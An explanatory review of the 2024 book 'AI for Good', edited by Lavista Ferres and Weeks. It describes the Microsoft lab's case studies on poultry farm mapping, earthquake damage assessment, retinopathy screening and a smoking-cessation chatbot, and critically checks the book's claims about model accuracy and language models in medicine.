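# "AI for Good" (2024), edited by Juan M. Lavista Ferres and William B. Weeks

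## What the book contains and who made it

*AI for Good: Applications in Sustainability, Humanitarian Action, and Health* collects case studies in which researchers at Microsoft and their outside partners describe how they applied artificial intelligence to problems such as finding whales in satellite images, assessing buildings after an earthquake and screening premature babies for an eye disease. Juan M. Lavista Ferres and William B. Weeks edited the volume, Microsoft's president Brad Smith wrote the foreword, and Wiley published it on April 9, 2024, according to GeekWire's *Can AI save the world?*. The projects all come from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, a philanthropic research group.

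Outside the lab's name, "AI for good" usually means applying AI to conservation, disaster relief, health and similar problems, often with charities, governments or universities. The United Nations holds an annual conference under the same name. Two other books have similar titles. Josh Tyrangiel's *AI for Good* (2026) is a journalist's reporting on AI in schools, hospitals and government, and *An Optimist's Account of Artificial Intelligence* (Barrett, 2026) reviews it. *AI for Social Good* (2024) is by Rahul Dodhia, a member of the lab who also co-wrote three chapters of the Wiley volume.

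All author royalties from *AI for Good* are to go to humanitarian relief, according to the publisher's description in K12 Savings' listing. Microsoft's page for the book names the American Red Cross as the recipient but uses the looser term "all proceeds"; royalties are only the authors' share of what a book earns.

### The lab and its two editors

Lavista Ferres co-founded the lab in 2018 and directs it. According to his Microsoft biography, he spent six years at the Inter-American Development Bank in Washington, where he used data to judge whether programmes against poverty and inequality worked. He joined Microsoft in 2009 to run randomised experiments for its product groups and later led a data team at Bing. In an interview for Microsoft's *FYAI* series, he traces the lab back to early research on sudden infant death syndrome, the unexplained death of a seemingly healthy baby. That work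 persuaded him that AI could help with such problems, and that most organisations working on them had neither the experts nor the computers to use it.

Weeks is an economist and a board-certified psychiatrist. He spent 30 years at Dartmouth Medical School studying health systems and how people use them, and he now runs the lab's health programme. In an interview with the Fulbrighter Network, *Snapshots presents William B. Weeks on 'AI for Good'* (2024), he connected the book to a year teaching in Marseille in 2016. Many of his students came from sub-Saharan Africa, and what they told him about health care at home made him wonder whether newer methods of analysis could help.

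Weeks explains in the introduction to *AI for Good* (2024) that the lab mostly serves non-profit organisations. Those that already have data scientists can get free credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Those that have data but lack the skills to analyse it can borrow the lab's scientists for a limited time on a specific project. The lab also takes on some work without a non-profit partner, such as rapid damage assessment after a disaster or maps of where Americans lack broadband.

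The lab's partners include the United Nations, the American Red Cross, The Nature Conservancy, Seattle Children's Hospital and several universities. They bring the problem and the subject expertise, and the lab does the data science. When the book came out, Microsoft counted more than 200 projects since 2018. By May 2026 the figure had passed 350, according to an author profile by IEEE (2026), the engineers' association. The lab has grown from three branches (Redmond, New York and Nairobi) to six, adding Abu Dhabi, Strasbourg and Uruguay.

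The lab chose the book's 27 case studies from more than 200 projects, or roughly one in eight. The case studies can show what the lab managed to do in particular cases, but readers can't use them to work out its overall success rate. Lavista Ferres writes in the opening pages that he learned more from his failures than from his successes.

Microsoft employs both editors and pays for the lab. Weeks names the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Brad Smith as its funders, so the foreword comes from one of the lab's backers. The book is best read as an organisation's account of its own work.

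### Five parts, 31 chapters, 27 case studies

The main text runs to about 350 pages in five parts. The chapter list in O'Reilly's *AI for Good*, an online edition for subscribers, and the page numbers in the publisher's contents list give this picture:

| Part | Chapters | Pages | Case studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I. Primer on AI and machine learning | 1–3 | 1–38 | 0 |
| II. Sustainability | 4–13 | 39–132 | 10 |
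| III. Humanitarian action | 14–22 | 133–221 | 9 |
| IV. Health | 23–31 | 222–328 | 8 |
| V. Summary, looking forward and resources | unnumbered | 329–350 | 0 |

Part IV has nine chapters but only eight case studies, because chapter 31 is an essay. This brings the book's total to 27 case studies, the number Lavista Ferres also gave in an interview with Tonie Marie Gordon of *Nonprofit Quarterly*. But in an article for the magazine Impakter, also titled *AI for Good*, Pavicevic (2024) wrote that the book has 30 chapters, each on a different project.

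The editors wrote the primer's three chapters. Weeks explains what artificial intelligence is, Lavista Ferres covers its uses and limitations, and together they explain common processes and terms. The chapter on limitations is by far the longest, at 24 pages. It also introduces large language models such as GPT-4, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next.

Four of the ten sustainability chapters deal with wild animals: recognising them in sound recordings, spotting whales from space, working out the social networks of giraffes, and reducing conflict between people and wildlife in Kenya's Maasai Mara. Others map industrial poultry farms, solar farms in India and glacial lakes, or forecast how solar panels degrade. Another covers tourism that depends on nature.

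The humanitarian part has the most varied topics. Two chapters are about assessing building damage, one of them after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, and others are about classifying types of dwelling or analysing food security. The part also covers an open dataset for recognising banknotes, meant for assistive technology, as well as broadband access in the United States, news reports on the Syrian war, online misinformation and the case for open data.

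In the health part, five chapters cover detecting or managing a particular condition: middle ear disease, leprosy, prostate cancer that has spread, pancreatic cysts, and retinopathy of prematurity, which can blind babies born early if not treated in time. The other three case studies cover the long-term effects of COVID-19, a chatbot that helps smokers quit, and using satellite images to map population movement. Weeks closes the part with his essay on GPT models in medicine, which has sections on radiology, how patients manage their own care, and public health.

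The final part opens with an epilogue credited to the lab as a whole, "Getting Good at AI for Good", which gathers practical lessons from the lab's projects. Next is an essay by Will Marshall and Andrew Zolli, of the satellite company Planet, on AI and satellites in planetary emergencies. The part ends with a short list of further resources.

The book's subjects overlap with the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, but no chapter title mentions the goals and the editors did not arrange the book around them. The abstract in the Technical University of Munich's library catalogue may therefore mislead readers, because it presents the book as an explanation of how AI can help meet the goals.

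### One template, and two ideas of the reader

Every case study has the same six headings: "Executive Summary", "Why Is This Important?", "Methods Used", "Findings", "Discussion" and "What We Learned". A few chapters add subheadings where a project had several components. The chapter on retinopathy of prematurity, for instance, has separate methods subheadings for selecting images, classifying them and building a phone app, according to the contents list in the Arlington, Virginia public library's entry for the book.

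The common format makes it easy to compare a giraffe project with a leprosy project, or to read only the summaries and lessons, but it leaves little room for technical detail. The case studies average about ten pages. The shortest, on leprosy, is six pages long, and its methods section starts on one page and ends on the next. The publisher advertises replicable methods and reusable code, but anyone rebuilding one of these models would probably also need the research paper behind the chapter. The lab has published in journals such as *Nature Communications*, *JAMA Ophthalmology* and *Scientific Reports*. Such papers are often easier to access than the book, since only its introduction and the openings of some chapters are free online.

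The editors have described the book's intended audience differently. Weeks told the Fulbrighter Network that they wrote it for the lay person, with a non-technical overview of the methods. Lavista Ferres told Gordon that he had been writing for practitioners, the kind of people the lab works with. The publisher's list of intended readers includes both groups: technical and non-technical professionals, policymakers, regulators, and the staff and volunteers of non-profit organisations.

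After publication, Lavista Ferres found that many members of the public wanted to learn about the subject too, and he said that if he could do it again he would try to make the book more accessible. He blamed some of the difficulty on jargon and on a human fondness for complexity, which he also criticises in the book. In Semafor's *A guide to applying AI to real-world problems*, an interview from just before publication, he said he hoped people already working on a serious problem would look at a chapter and realise they could do something similar. He also said that he had not used AI to write the book, although he often uses it to correct his English grammar.

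### The basic concepts

Weeks begins chapter 1 by defining intelligence as the ability to learn, by which he means both acquiring knowledge and applying it. In chapter 2, Lavista Ferres says that "artificial intelligence" is in many ways a marketing term, and that in practice people who use it mostly mean machine learning.

He explains machine learning by contrasting it with ordinary programming. A programmer normally works out the rules and writes them as code. In machine learning, people supply data and a criterion of success, and an algorithm derives the rules that best meet the criterion. He therefore calls data "the new code". The idea predates computers, since linear regression, one of the methods he lists, goes back to the early 19th century.

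His example is the price of a house. Suppose the only thing known about each house is its floor area. One can collect past sales, plot area against price, and look for a line that fits the points:

predicted price = *a* + *b* × floor area

The algorithm finds *a* and *b*, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual prices. It calculates *b*, the value of a square foot, from the sales data, so nobody has to supply it. A modern image model works on the same principle, but its inputs are pixels and it may have millions of adjustable numbers instead of two.

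In this example, the actual sale price of each house is a label, the correct answer attached to a training example. House sale records already include the price, but most of the lab's material has no labels until somebody adds them, for example by marking a building in a satellite image as "damaged" or recording whether a photograph of a baby's eye shows disease. This is one reason the lab needs partners who know the subject.

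In chapter 3 Weeks and Lavista Ferres describe the usual order of work. Researchers first get permission to use a dataset, which for some kinds of data requires review by an ethics board. They then check whether the data are good enough and plentiful enough. If not, they may have to use a simpler method or abandon the study. Next they split the data at random into three sets. The algorithm derives its rules from the largest, the training set. Researchers use the validation set to compare and adjust versions of the model, and they reserve the test set to measure how well the finished model does on new examples.

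The random split guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not against a dataset that differs from the target population (the people, places or things on which someone will eventually use the model). If all the photographs come from one hospital, a random test set does too.

Three measures are useful for reading the results of models that sort cases into yes and no:

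- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the model finds.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model correctly passes over.
- Precision is the share of the model's positive results that are true cases.

Medical writers often call precision "positive predictive value", as in the University of Florida's *Interpreting AI Predictions with Confidence*.

The three measures can differ widely. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 babies have a disease and a model flags 90 babies, 45 of them correctly. Its sensitivity is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Its specificity is about 95%, because it wrongly flags 45 of the 950 healthy babies. But its precision is only 50%, because healthy babies are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces as many false alarms as correct flags. Whether such a model is good enough depends on the consequences of its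 errors, since an unnecessary second examination takes some of a doctor's time, while a missed case could lead to a child losing their sight.

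## How four of the book's projects work

The sample sizes and error rates for the projects in chapters 10, 16, 26 and 29 come mostly from papers and technical reports that the lab and its partners published separately from the book.

### Finding poultry farms from the air

American regulators don't know where all the country's industrial livestock farms are. One such farm can produce more manure than a city of a million people, and the waste often pollutes nearby water. The Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that nearly 60% of these farms have no permit. For the project in chapter 10, the lab worked with Daniel Ho's RegLab at Stanford University to find the country's industrial poultry farms. Robinson, Chugg and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Mapping industrial poultry operations at scale with deep learning and aerial imagery* that people would need about 100,000 hours to search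 the country's farmland by eye.

The team used existing labels from the US Geological Survey, which had outlined 6,013 poultry barns on the Delmarva Peninsula, on the Atlantic coast, for a study of how migratory birds pass diseases to farms. The team trained its model on the northern part of the peninsula and tested it on the southern part.

One peninsula is a narrow sample of a whole country, so the team expanded its training data in two ways. It added older aerial photographs of the same barns, dating back to 2010 but excluding years before a barn was there, which raised the number of labelled examples from 5,280 to 24,867. It also rotated the training images at random, because most Delmarva barns run east to west to catch the wind, and the wind blows differently elsewhere. When the team tested its models on rotated images, those trained with rotation found 22 percentage points more of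 the barn area than those trained without it.

The model is a neural network that sorts every pixel into "barn" or "background". On its own it sees far too many barns. In the southern test area it found 97% of the real ones, but only 27% of its detections were correct. The team therefore added a second step, in which software joins neighbouring barn pixels into a single object and discards the object if

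- its area is below 525 or above 8,106 square metres,
- it is less than 3.4 times or more than about 20.5 times as long as it is wide, or
- it touches a road on OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain.

The limits on size and shape come from the labelled barns. These simple rules work because a few large companies control most American poultry production and require their contract farmers to build barns to a standard. With the filter, precision rose to 87% and recall fell only to 95%. Across the country, the network marked 7.1 million objects and the filter kept 360,857 of them. The whole run took about two and a half days on one cloud machine.

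For a harder test, the team used ten California farming counties where annotators had looked for livestock farms in a separate project. A detection counted as correct if it lay within 100 metres of a known poultry farm, a looser standard than in Delmarva, where it had to overlap a labelled barn by more than half. Recall was 86.9% and precision 83.0%. The precision figure is uncertain because the annotators had inspected only parts of each county, and the calculation excludes detections everywhere else. If all of those were wrong, precision would be 18.8%. That is a worst case, because the team found likely farms that the annotators had missed, as well as false alarms in the desert around San Diego. A regulator could reasonably use the map to list places to check, but not to count barns.

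Even so, the model can expose gaps in official data. The national Census of Agriculture listed no poultry operations with more than 400 birds in Sussex County, Delaware, or Robeson County, North Carolina. The model found thousands of barns in both, and the team confirmed them by looking at the images. The Robeson result is more impressive because Sussex County is on the Delmarva Peninsula, where the model ought to do well.

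The model's most common false alarms are roads missing from OpenStreetMap and other long, thin features such as railways. It also can't find cattle or pig farms, which look different from above. Robinson and colleagues publicly released the map, the model and the code. They suggest that inspectors could use the map to set priorities, but they had no example of an agency doing so when they published in December 2021. The map is a snapshot, and the government photographs each state again about every three years.

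### Mapping earthquake damage in Turkey

Two earthquakes, with magnitudes of 7.8 and 7.7, hit southern Turkey and northern Syria on February 6, 2023. *Damage Assessment Following the 2023 Earthquake in Turkey* (chapter 16), by Robinson, Fobi and Ortiz, describes how the lab worked with Turkey's disaster agency to estimate damage in four cities, using satellite images from the first three days. They estimated that 3,849 buildings were damaged or destroyed. Kahramanmaraş was the worst hit, with visible damage to 7.44% of its buildings. The lab had already published the same figures in Robinson, Gupta and colleagues' *Turkey Earthquake Report* (2023).

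A model trained on past disasters usually does worse on a new one because the buildings, type of damage and satellite angle differ. The lab solved this by fitting the model to the new images. *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) describes the steps. The team began with a neural network trained on xBD, a public collection of before-and-after images from 19 disasters. People then labeled parts of the new images as background, damaged building or undamaged building. The team trained the network further on those labels and used it to classify the rest of the images.

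The model only has to work on the rest of the same image, so it is meant to fit that image closely, which would be a failure in most machine learning.

The network classifies pixels, but rescuers need to know about buildings. The team therefore laid the results over existing maps of building outlines and calculated, for each building:

damaged share = damaged pixels inside the outline ÷ all usable pixels inside the outline

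Users of the map then choose a cut-off. Ramachandran and colleagues counted a building as damaged if the share was above 40%.

They checked the map against the condition of hospitals and dialysis centres in three cities. Seven of the 38 facilities were damaged, and the model found three of them, a sensitivity of 42.9%. With so few cases, that estimate is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 10% to 82%). Specificity was 93.5%. A rival model from Google had the same sensitivity, but the two often disagreed about which facilities were damaged.

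The lab's model found all three damaged hospitals but none of the four damaged dialysis centres. The researchers checked its hospital results against the judgment of two people looking at satellite images, and its dialysis centre results against reports from the ground. Four centres are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model mostly detects what a person can see from above.

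The researchers also found total ruins that one or both models had marked as undamaged, and outlines that merged several small buildings into one. When they looked at neighbourhoods instead of single buildings, sensitivity rose to 71.4%, but specificity fell to 87.1%. For now, the map is better at showing which districts need help than whether a particular clinic is standing. *After Disaster, AI Models Support Rapid Understanding of Health Facility Damage* (2025), from Direct Relief, the aid organisation where Schroeder works, similarly concludes that the approach is promising but that many questions remain before response agencies can fully trust it.

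Of the four projects, this one has grown the most. The following month, the lab and the American Red Cross used a similar workflow after a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023) reports that it took under two hours per satellite image. Checks on the ground showed a precision of 86% and a recall of 80%.

By July 2026 the lab had responded to 31 disasters and turned the workflow into a free web platform, which Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) describe in *HASTE*. An analyst who can't program can label part of an image, train a model and review the map in one or two hours. A second, faster method needs only a few labelled buildings and updates its predictions in seconds, but it can't detect damage outside known building outlines.

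Cloud is still a serious obstacle. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building outlines around Black River. For the buildings it could assess there, the lab measured a recall of 96% and a precision of 82%. These figures can't be fairly compared with the much worse ones from Turkey, because in Jamaica experts checked the results by looking at the imagery. The figures therefore measure agreement with the experts' visual judgment and don't account for damage hidden under an intact roof.

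### Screening premature babies with a phone

Lavista Ferres chose the project on retinopathy of prematurity when Pavicevic asked him for the most exciting one in the book. In this disease, blood vessels grow abnormally in the retina of a baby born early and can eventually detach it. Doctors can prevent blindness with laser treatment or injections, but in the United States they are supposed to treat within 48 hours of recognising that a baby needs it. That requires regular examinations, and the special cameras for photographing babies' eyes cost $50,000 to $140,000, according to *Image harmonization and deep learning automated classification of plus disease*.

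The lab's equipment costs about $1,000, including the phone. The examiner wears the phone on a headband and films through a magnifying lens held over the baby's dilated eye. Software then does three things:

1. It looks for the circular edge of the lens in the video frames and crops the picture to it.
2. A neural network picks out the frames that show the retina clearly.
3. A second network estimates the probability that each of those frames shows the disease.

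The main evidence comes from *AI-Enabled Screening for Retinopathy of Prematurity in Low-Resource Settings* (Ortiz, Patiño and colleagues, 2025), which both editors co-wrote and which appeared a year after the book. The team collected 524 videos of 512 babies in Mexico and Argentina, 151 of whom had the disease. Three pediatric ophthalmologists labelled the frames, and the team trained the second network on 1,664 of them, penalising it more heavily for missed cases than for false alarms. The software found usable pictures in 82.5% of the 456 test videos, so roughly one baby in six would need filming again.

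To compare the model with doctors, the researchers randomly selected 50 of the test videos and chose two or three frames from each. Three pediatric ophthalmologists and the model judged the same frames, and a baby counted as a positive case if at least one frame was judged positive.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 93.3% | 55.2% | 66.7% |
| Ophthalmologists' consensus | 73.3% | 75.9% | 76.7% |

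In the study, the model missed fewer sick babies than the doctors did, but it wrongly flagged nearly half of the healthy ones and made more mistakes overall. These results don't support what Lavista Ferres told Semafor in March 2024, that the model could diagnose the disease "as well as an ophthalmologist", or the similar claim he made to Pavicevic.

The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage because they saw a few still frames, while the correct answers came from ophthalmologists who had watched the entire videos. Nobody compared the model with a doctor examining a baby in person.

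The model's sensitivity is also less certain than the published 95% interval of 86.4% to 100% implies. That interval seems to be based on all 50 babies, but sensitivity depends only on those with the disease, and judging by the percentages there were about 15 of them. Finding 14 out of 15 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 70% to 99%. The researchers also counted every stage of the disease as positive, including the mild first stage, so the result doesn't show how well the model finds the babies who need treatment.

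### Is AI the only solution?

Lavista Ferres argues that AI is "the only solution we have" because there are too few specialists. He told Pavicevic that the world has about 200,000 ophthalmologists, of whom 10,000 are pediatric, while millions of babies born each year should be screened. Even if the specialists were spread perfectly around the world and worked day and night, there wouldn't be enough of them.

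The arithmetic doesn't support his claim, if the claim is taken literally. Suppose five million babies a year needed five examinations each (both numbers are invented). Each of the 10,000 pediatric ophthalmologists would have to do 2,500 examinations a year, or about ten per working day. That would be a heavy load on top of their other patients, but people working around the clock could manage it.

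His stronger argument is that specialists are unevenly distributed. Some countries have no ophthalmologists, and Ortiz and colleagues note that even in the US, 90% of counties had no pediatric ophthalmologist in 2022. Screening programmes have brought the disease under control in rich countries, mostly without AI, but poorer countries can't easily copy programmes that depend on scarce doctors and expensive cameras.

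Distant hospitals can also send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *Comparison of RetCam and Smartphone-Based Photography for Retinopathy of Prematurity Screening* summarises earlier research in which the most widely used camera for this purpose had high sensitivity and specificity compared with a bedside examination. But the camera's price and bulk have limited its use. A phone avoids both problems and can be useful even without AI, since the correct diagnoses in the lab's own study came from ophthalmologists watching phone videos.

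Remote reading still takes a specialist's time for every baby, and *Teleophthalmology and retina* describes a workforce too small to meet demand even in rich countries. A model could help by passing on only the suspicious cases. How much it would help depends on its error rates. In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 babies (5%) have the disease. The first column below is for a hypothetical good model, with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The second uses the rates from the study.

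| | Good model | Rates from the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sick babies found | 475 | 467 |
| Sick babies missed | 25 | 33 |
| False alarms | 950 | 4,256 |
| Babies sent to a specialist | 1,425 | 4,723 |
| Precision | 33% | 10% |

With the good model, two out of three alarms are false, but specialists see only a seventh of the babies. At the study's rates, they would have to see almost half. That would still reduce their workload, but by much less than the interviews suggest, and the babies whom the model missed might not be checked again.

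AI is one way to help a small workforce serve more babies, and it would probably work best together with remote reading. Neither removes the need for a pediatric ophthalmologist to treat the baby, as Lavista Ferres stresses. As of April 2025, a specialist still confirmed every result. Ortiz and colleagues wanted tests outside Latin America and comparisons with more doctors.

### A chatbot for quitting smoking

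About 1.3 billion people smoke and most of them want to stop, but health professionals help with only 5% of attempts. Jonathan Bricker, a psychologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, built QuitBot to offer something like a conversation with a counsellor by phone. *Conversational Chatbot for Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (Bricker, 2024) describes the four years of design work, in which the lab was one of the partners.

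The team analysed 159 recorded counselling calls, about 63 hours, to learn which topics come up and in what order. It also interviewed smokers and tested prototypes with them. The smokers preferred a female coach, and one suggested the name Ellen. The finished programme had 42 days of conversations, each two to three minutes long, on subjects such as choosing a quit date, coping with cravings and recovering from a lapse.

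Between September 2018 and June 2019 the team randomly assigned smokers to one of three groups and analysed 404 of them. One group got QuitBot through Facebook Messenger. Another got SmokefreeTXT, a free text-message programme from the US National Cancer Institute that also lasts 42 days. A small third group waited three months for QuitBot. After three months the team asked everyone whether they had gone 30 days without a cigarette, and 96% answered.

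| | All who answered | Those who finished the programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuitBot | 59 of 190 (31.1%) | 39 of 62 (63%) |
| SmokefreeTXT | 50 of 144 (34.7%) | 45 of 117 (38.5%) |
| Waiting group | 4 of 54 (7%) | – |

The paper's abstract gives the right-hand column, where QuitBot did much better than the text messages. The left-hand column is the fairer comparison, and QuitBot did slightly worse there. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of quitting in the two groups, was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.29), so the trial didn't show which programme was better.

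Randomisation makes the groups comparable only as long as everyone stays in them. About a third of the QuitBot users finished, compared with four fifths of the SmokefreeTXT users. SmokefreeTXT users received the text messages whether or not they replied, while QuitBot users had to keep up 42 days of conversation to finish. People who do that are probably more determined to quit to begin with, and those who start smoking again have a good reason to stop chatting.

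People given QuitBot were clearly more likely to quit than people waiting for it, with an odds ratio of 5.97 (2.04 to 17.45). Some of the difference may come from people putting off their attempt until they got the app, and no test confirmed people's reports that they had quit. The result is still reasonable evidence that a structured programme helps, whether or not a chatbot delivers it.

The quit rates in the table also come from a trial of an older version of QuitBot than the one now on offer. Facebook intermittently blocked access to the bot, and users complained that it couldn't answer their questions. The team then moved QuitBot to its own app and wrote a library of 11,000 questions and answers. An adapted version of the large language model GPT-3.5 handles questions that the library doesn't cover.

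Fred Hutch (2024) released the app to the public for free that January, and QuitBot's website still offered it in August 2026 while asking for donations. A much larger trial, which enrolled 1,647 smokers, should settle how QuitBot compares with SmokefreeTXT. According to the copy of its registry entry at Syfrah, the main outcome is whether, one year after joining, participants have gone the past 30 days without smoking, confirmed by a saliva test. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *An Innovative Conversational Agent (Quitbot) for Smoking Cessation*, a later copy of the same entry, lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

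## What the book says about limits and responsible use

Most of the book's general advice about what can go wrong is in the epilogue and in chapter 2, "Artificial Intelligence: Its Application and Limitations". The University of Pennsylvania library's catalogue lists chapter 2's subheadings, which give its main lessons: bias can fool models, predictive power does not imply causation, algorithms can discriminate, models can cheat, and they may fail to generalise beyond the kind of data they learned from. Only the chapter's opening is free online, so the examples below come from Lavista Ferres's interviews and from a paper by the lab. In *Q&A*, an interview with Jessica Hagen for the health technology site MobiHealthNews, he said that the book covers both the skin cancer problem and the point about causation.

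### When the data mislead

Researchers have trained many models to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from photographs of moles. Lavista Ferres explained to Gordon that most of those photographs show white patients, who are more prone to skin cancer and more likely to get treatment for it. The models therefore learn what melanoma looks like on pale skin, and are likely to miss cancers or flag harmless moles on darker skin.

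An overall accuracy score can hide a model's failures on groups that are rare in the test data. Suppose 95 of 100 test photographs show pale skin. A model that gets all of those right and the other five wrong is 95% accurate but useless to the people in those five. Lavista Ferres advises defining the target population before building a model, then investing in data that represent it.

More representative data won't always help, because accurate and complete data can still be unfair. An example from the Gordon interview is a bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan. Disposable income would be a good guide, but the bank can't observe it. The bank can observe race, and disposable income varies by race, so a model can use race as a substitute.

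In an invented example, 80% of people with enough disposable income repay their loans and 40% of the others do, whatever their race. If three quarters of group A have enough but only half of group B do, then 70% of group A and 60% of group B will repay. A model given only a borrower's group will predict those rates and be right on average. But someone in group B with enough disposable income will get a score of 60% when their real chance of repaying is 80%. Records on a million more borrowers wouldn't change that. Deleting race from the data might not either, since a postcode can often stand in for it.

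*Becoming Good at AI for Good* (Kshirsagar, Robinson et al., 2021), a paper by the lab's staff, describes a model that predicted the late effects of chemotherapy. The model performed better when it included every drug a patient had taken. But earlier clinical research had linked only some of those drugs to late effects, so the team concluded that the other correlations were probably spurious and that those drugs didn't belong in the model. A drug can predict later illness without causing it, for instance if doctors mostly give it to the sickest patients. Lavista Ferres told Hagen that "explainable AI", methods that show what a model relied on, doesn't solve this problem. These methods can show that the model used a drug in its prediction, but not that the drug caused harm.

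The chapter uses "cheating" to mean shortcut learning, in which a model reaches the right answer by an easier route than its makers intended. Kshirsagar and colleagues cite earlier research on chest X-rays collected to detect pneumonia, in which a model could identify the hospital system that had taken the images. If one hospital has more pneumonia patients than another, a model can score well by recognising the hospital, but it will then fail at a new one. The remedy is to test the model on X-rays from machines whose images it wasn't trained on.

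Lavista Ferres told Hagen that every project goes through a responsible AI review, which includes checking that the data are representative, and that the lab publishes its results in peer-reviewed journals. He also said the lab never takes on a project without a subject expert as a partner, because experts know how the data came about. These are sensible rules, but an interview is weak evidence of how strictly the lab applies them. Peer review also comes late. In the retinopathy project, Lavista Ferres was comparing the model to an ophthalmologist a year before the main study appeared.

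### What language models are supposed to change

Chapter 2 also has a much more hopeful section on large language models. In *Their capacity to emulate human language and thought is immensely powerful*, an excerpt from the book on Live Science, Lavista Ferres and Weeks describe benefits for people who write in a second language, people who can't program, and medicine.

The first benefit is personal for Lavista Ferres, who grew up in Uruguay. More than 70% of his lab's members come from the Global South and are not native speakers of English. He writes that about 95% of research appears in English, while only 4.7% of the world's people speak it as their first language. The gap somewhat overstates the barrier, because many more people learn English later. A language model can turn a clumsy draft into fluent English, improving its vocabulary as well as its grammar. He writes that everyone can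 now write English with confidence, but on Microsoft's WorkLab podcast he added that people need access to the technology.

He writes that his parents bought a computer when he was eight, a chance none of his friends had. He estimates that less than 0.5% of the world's population can code. Because GPT-4 can translate ordinary language into code, he expects such models to make programming accessible to hundreds of millions of people.

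The technical half of that forecast has held up very well. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. But people who can't read code still have trouble checking what an agent has built for them.

Lavista Ferres was less accurate about the pace of progress. Days before the book came out in April 2024, he told Semafor that models would keep improving after the jump of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, but "I don't expect another big step function." Progress since then has added up to far more than his remark suggests, though it arguably came in many smaller steps. The book gives GPT-4 passing the bar exam as an example of a milestone. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems,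 and the software agents of late 2026 go well beyond anything GPT-4 could do.

In the same interview he predicted that the book's examples would not soon look outdated, because people would still be running classification models in 15 or 20 years. That prediction looks safer, since the lab's disaster platform was still classifying buildings in 2026.

### Did GPT-4 beat the doctors?

Lavista Ferres and Weeks rely on a single study for medicine. They write that John Ayers and colleagues found GPT-4's answers more accurate and more empathetic than physicians', but the study doesn't quite support that.

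Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, randomly drew 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check their credentials. The questions dated from October 2022, and a physician had answered each one. That December, the researchers entered them into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. For each question, three health professionals from a team of five compared the two answers without knowing which was ChatGPT's. They chose the better answer and rated both for quality and empathy on a scale from 1 to 5.

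| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average quality | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Average empathy | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Average length | 211 words | 52 words |

The raters preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of their 585 evaluations. That is a large difference, and the book is right about empathy.

It names the wrong model, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three months after the test. This matters little because GPT-4 is the stronger model. The word "accurate" is a more serious mistake. The raters judged the overall quality of the information, which included accuracy, but they didn't score accuracy separately or check specifically for invented facts. Ayers and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

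They also acknowledge that the raters were co-authors of the study and might have mistaken length for empathy. The chatbot won only 62% of evaluations against the longest quarter of the physicians' answers. In one example, about a blow to the head, the physician's answer got the higher quality score, yet all three raters preferred the chatbot's. The physicians were volunteers writing short replies to strangers, so their replies are a poor guide to how doctors treat their own patients.

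Lavista Ferres repeated the claim about GPT-4 and accuracy to Gordon, and introduced it with "We did a study on this last year". Neither he nor Weeks is among the paper's 11 authors.

Later studies had mixed results. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large group of ordinary people online, who also rated the chatbot's answers higher. But they rated answers as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, and gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot answers attributed to a physician. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* did check for errors, using difficult questions about medicines, most of them from physicians. Factually wrong information was three to eight times as common in ChatGPT's answers as in the physicians'.

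Newer models do well on the kind of question that Ayers and colleagues used. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, assessors rated, in ten areas, answers to health questions from Reddit. They rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers favourably more than 90% of the time in nine areas, and GPT-5's in seven. They rated the physicians' replies unfavourably at least 45% of the time in nine areas. So the editors were probably right that language models could help people with everyday medical questions, but they cited the study by Ayers and colleagues for something it hadn't measured.

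### Practical lessons from the lab's projects

The epilogue, the AI for Good Lab's *Getting Good at AI for Good*, draws on more than 100 projects over five years. It appears to be an updated version of the 2021 paper by Kshirsagar and colleagues, with the same four headings (communication, data, modeling and impact) and the same number of takeaways (11). Its main lesson is to work with partner organisations that know the subject. The examples here come from the 2021 paper, which is free to read.

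The advice on communication is to correct inflated expectations early. One partner wanted a model to infer authors' intentions from isolated passages of one or two sentences, but had only a small collection of unlabelled texts. Kshirsagar and colleagues persuaded the partner to settle for sorting the passages by topic and helped to label them. The partner could then use text as a new source of data on how human activity affects environmental resources. Sometimes partners have to be told that AI can't help yet. For example, a model may be excellent at recognising common fish when a decision about a development project depends on a very rare species.

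Data cause trouble because partners usually collected them for another purpose. Suppose a conservation group has counted cattle in satellite images, some with pixels 10 centimetres across and others with pixels 50 centimetres across. A person can count the cattle in both, but a model trained on one kind will probably fail on the other, because a two-metre cow is 20 pixels long in the sharper images and only four in the others. If the group recorded each image's resolution, the lab can rescale the training examples to cover the whole range, but without that record the labels are much less useful.

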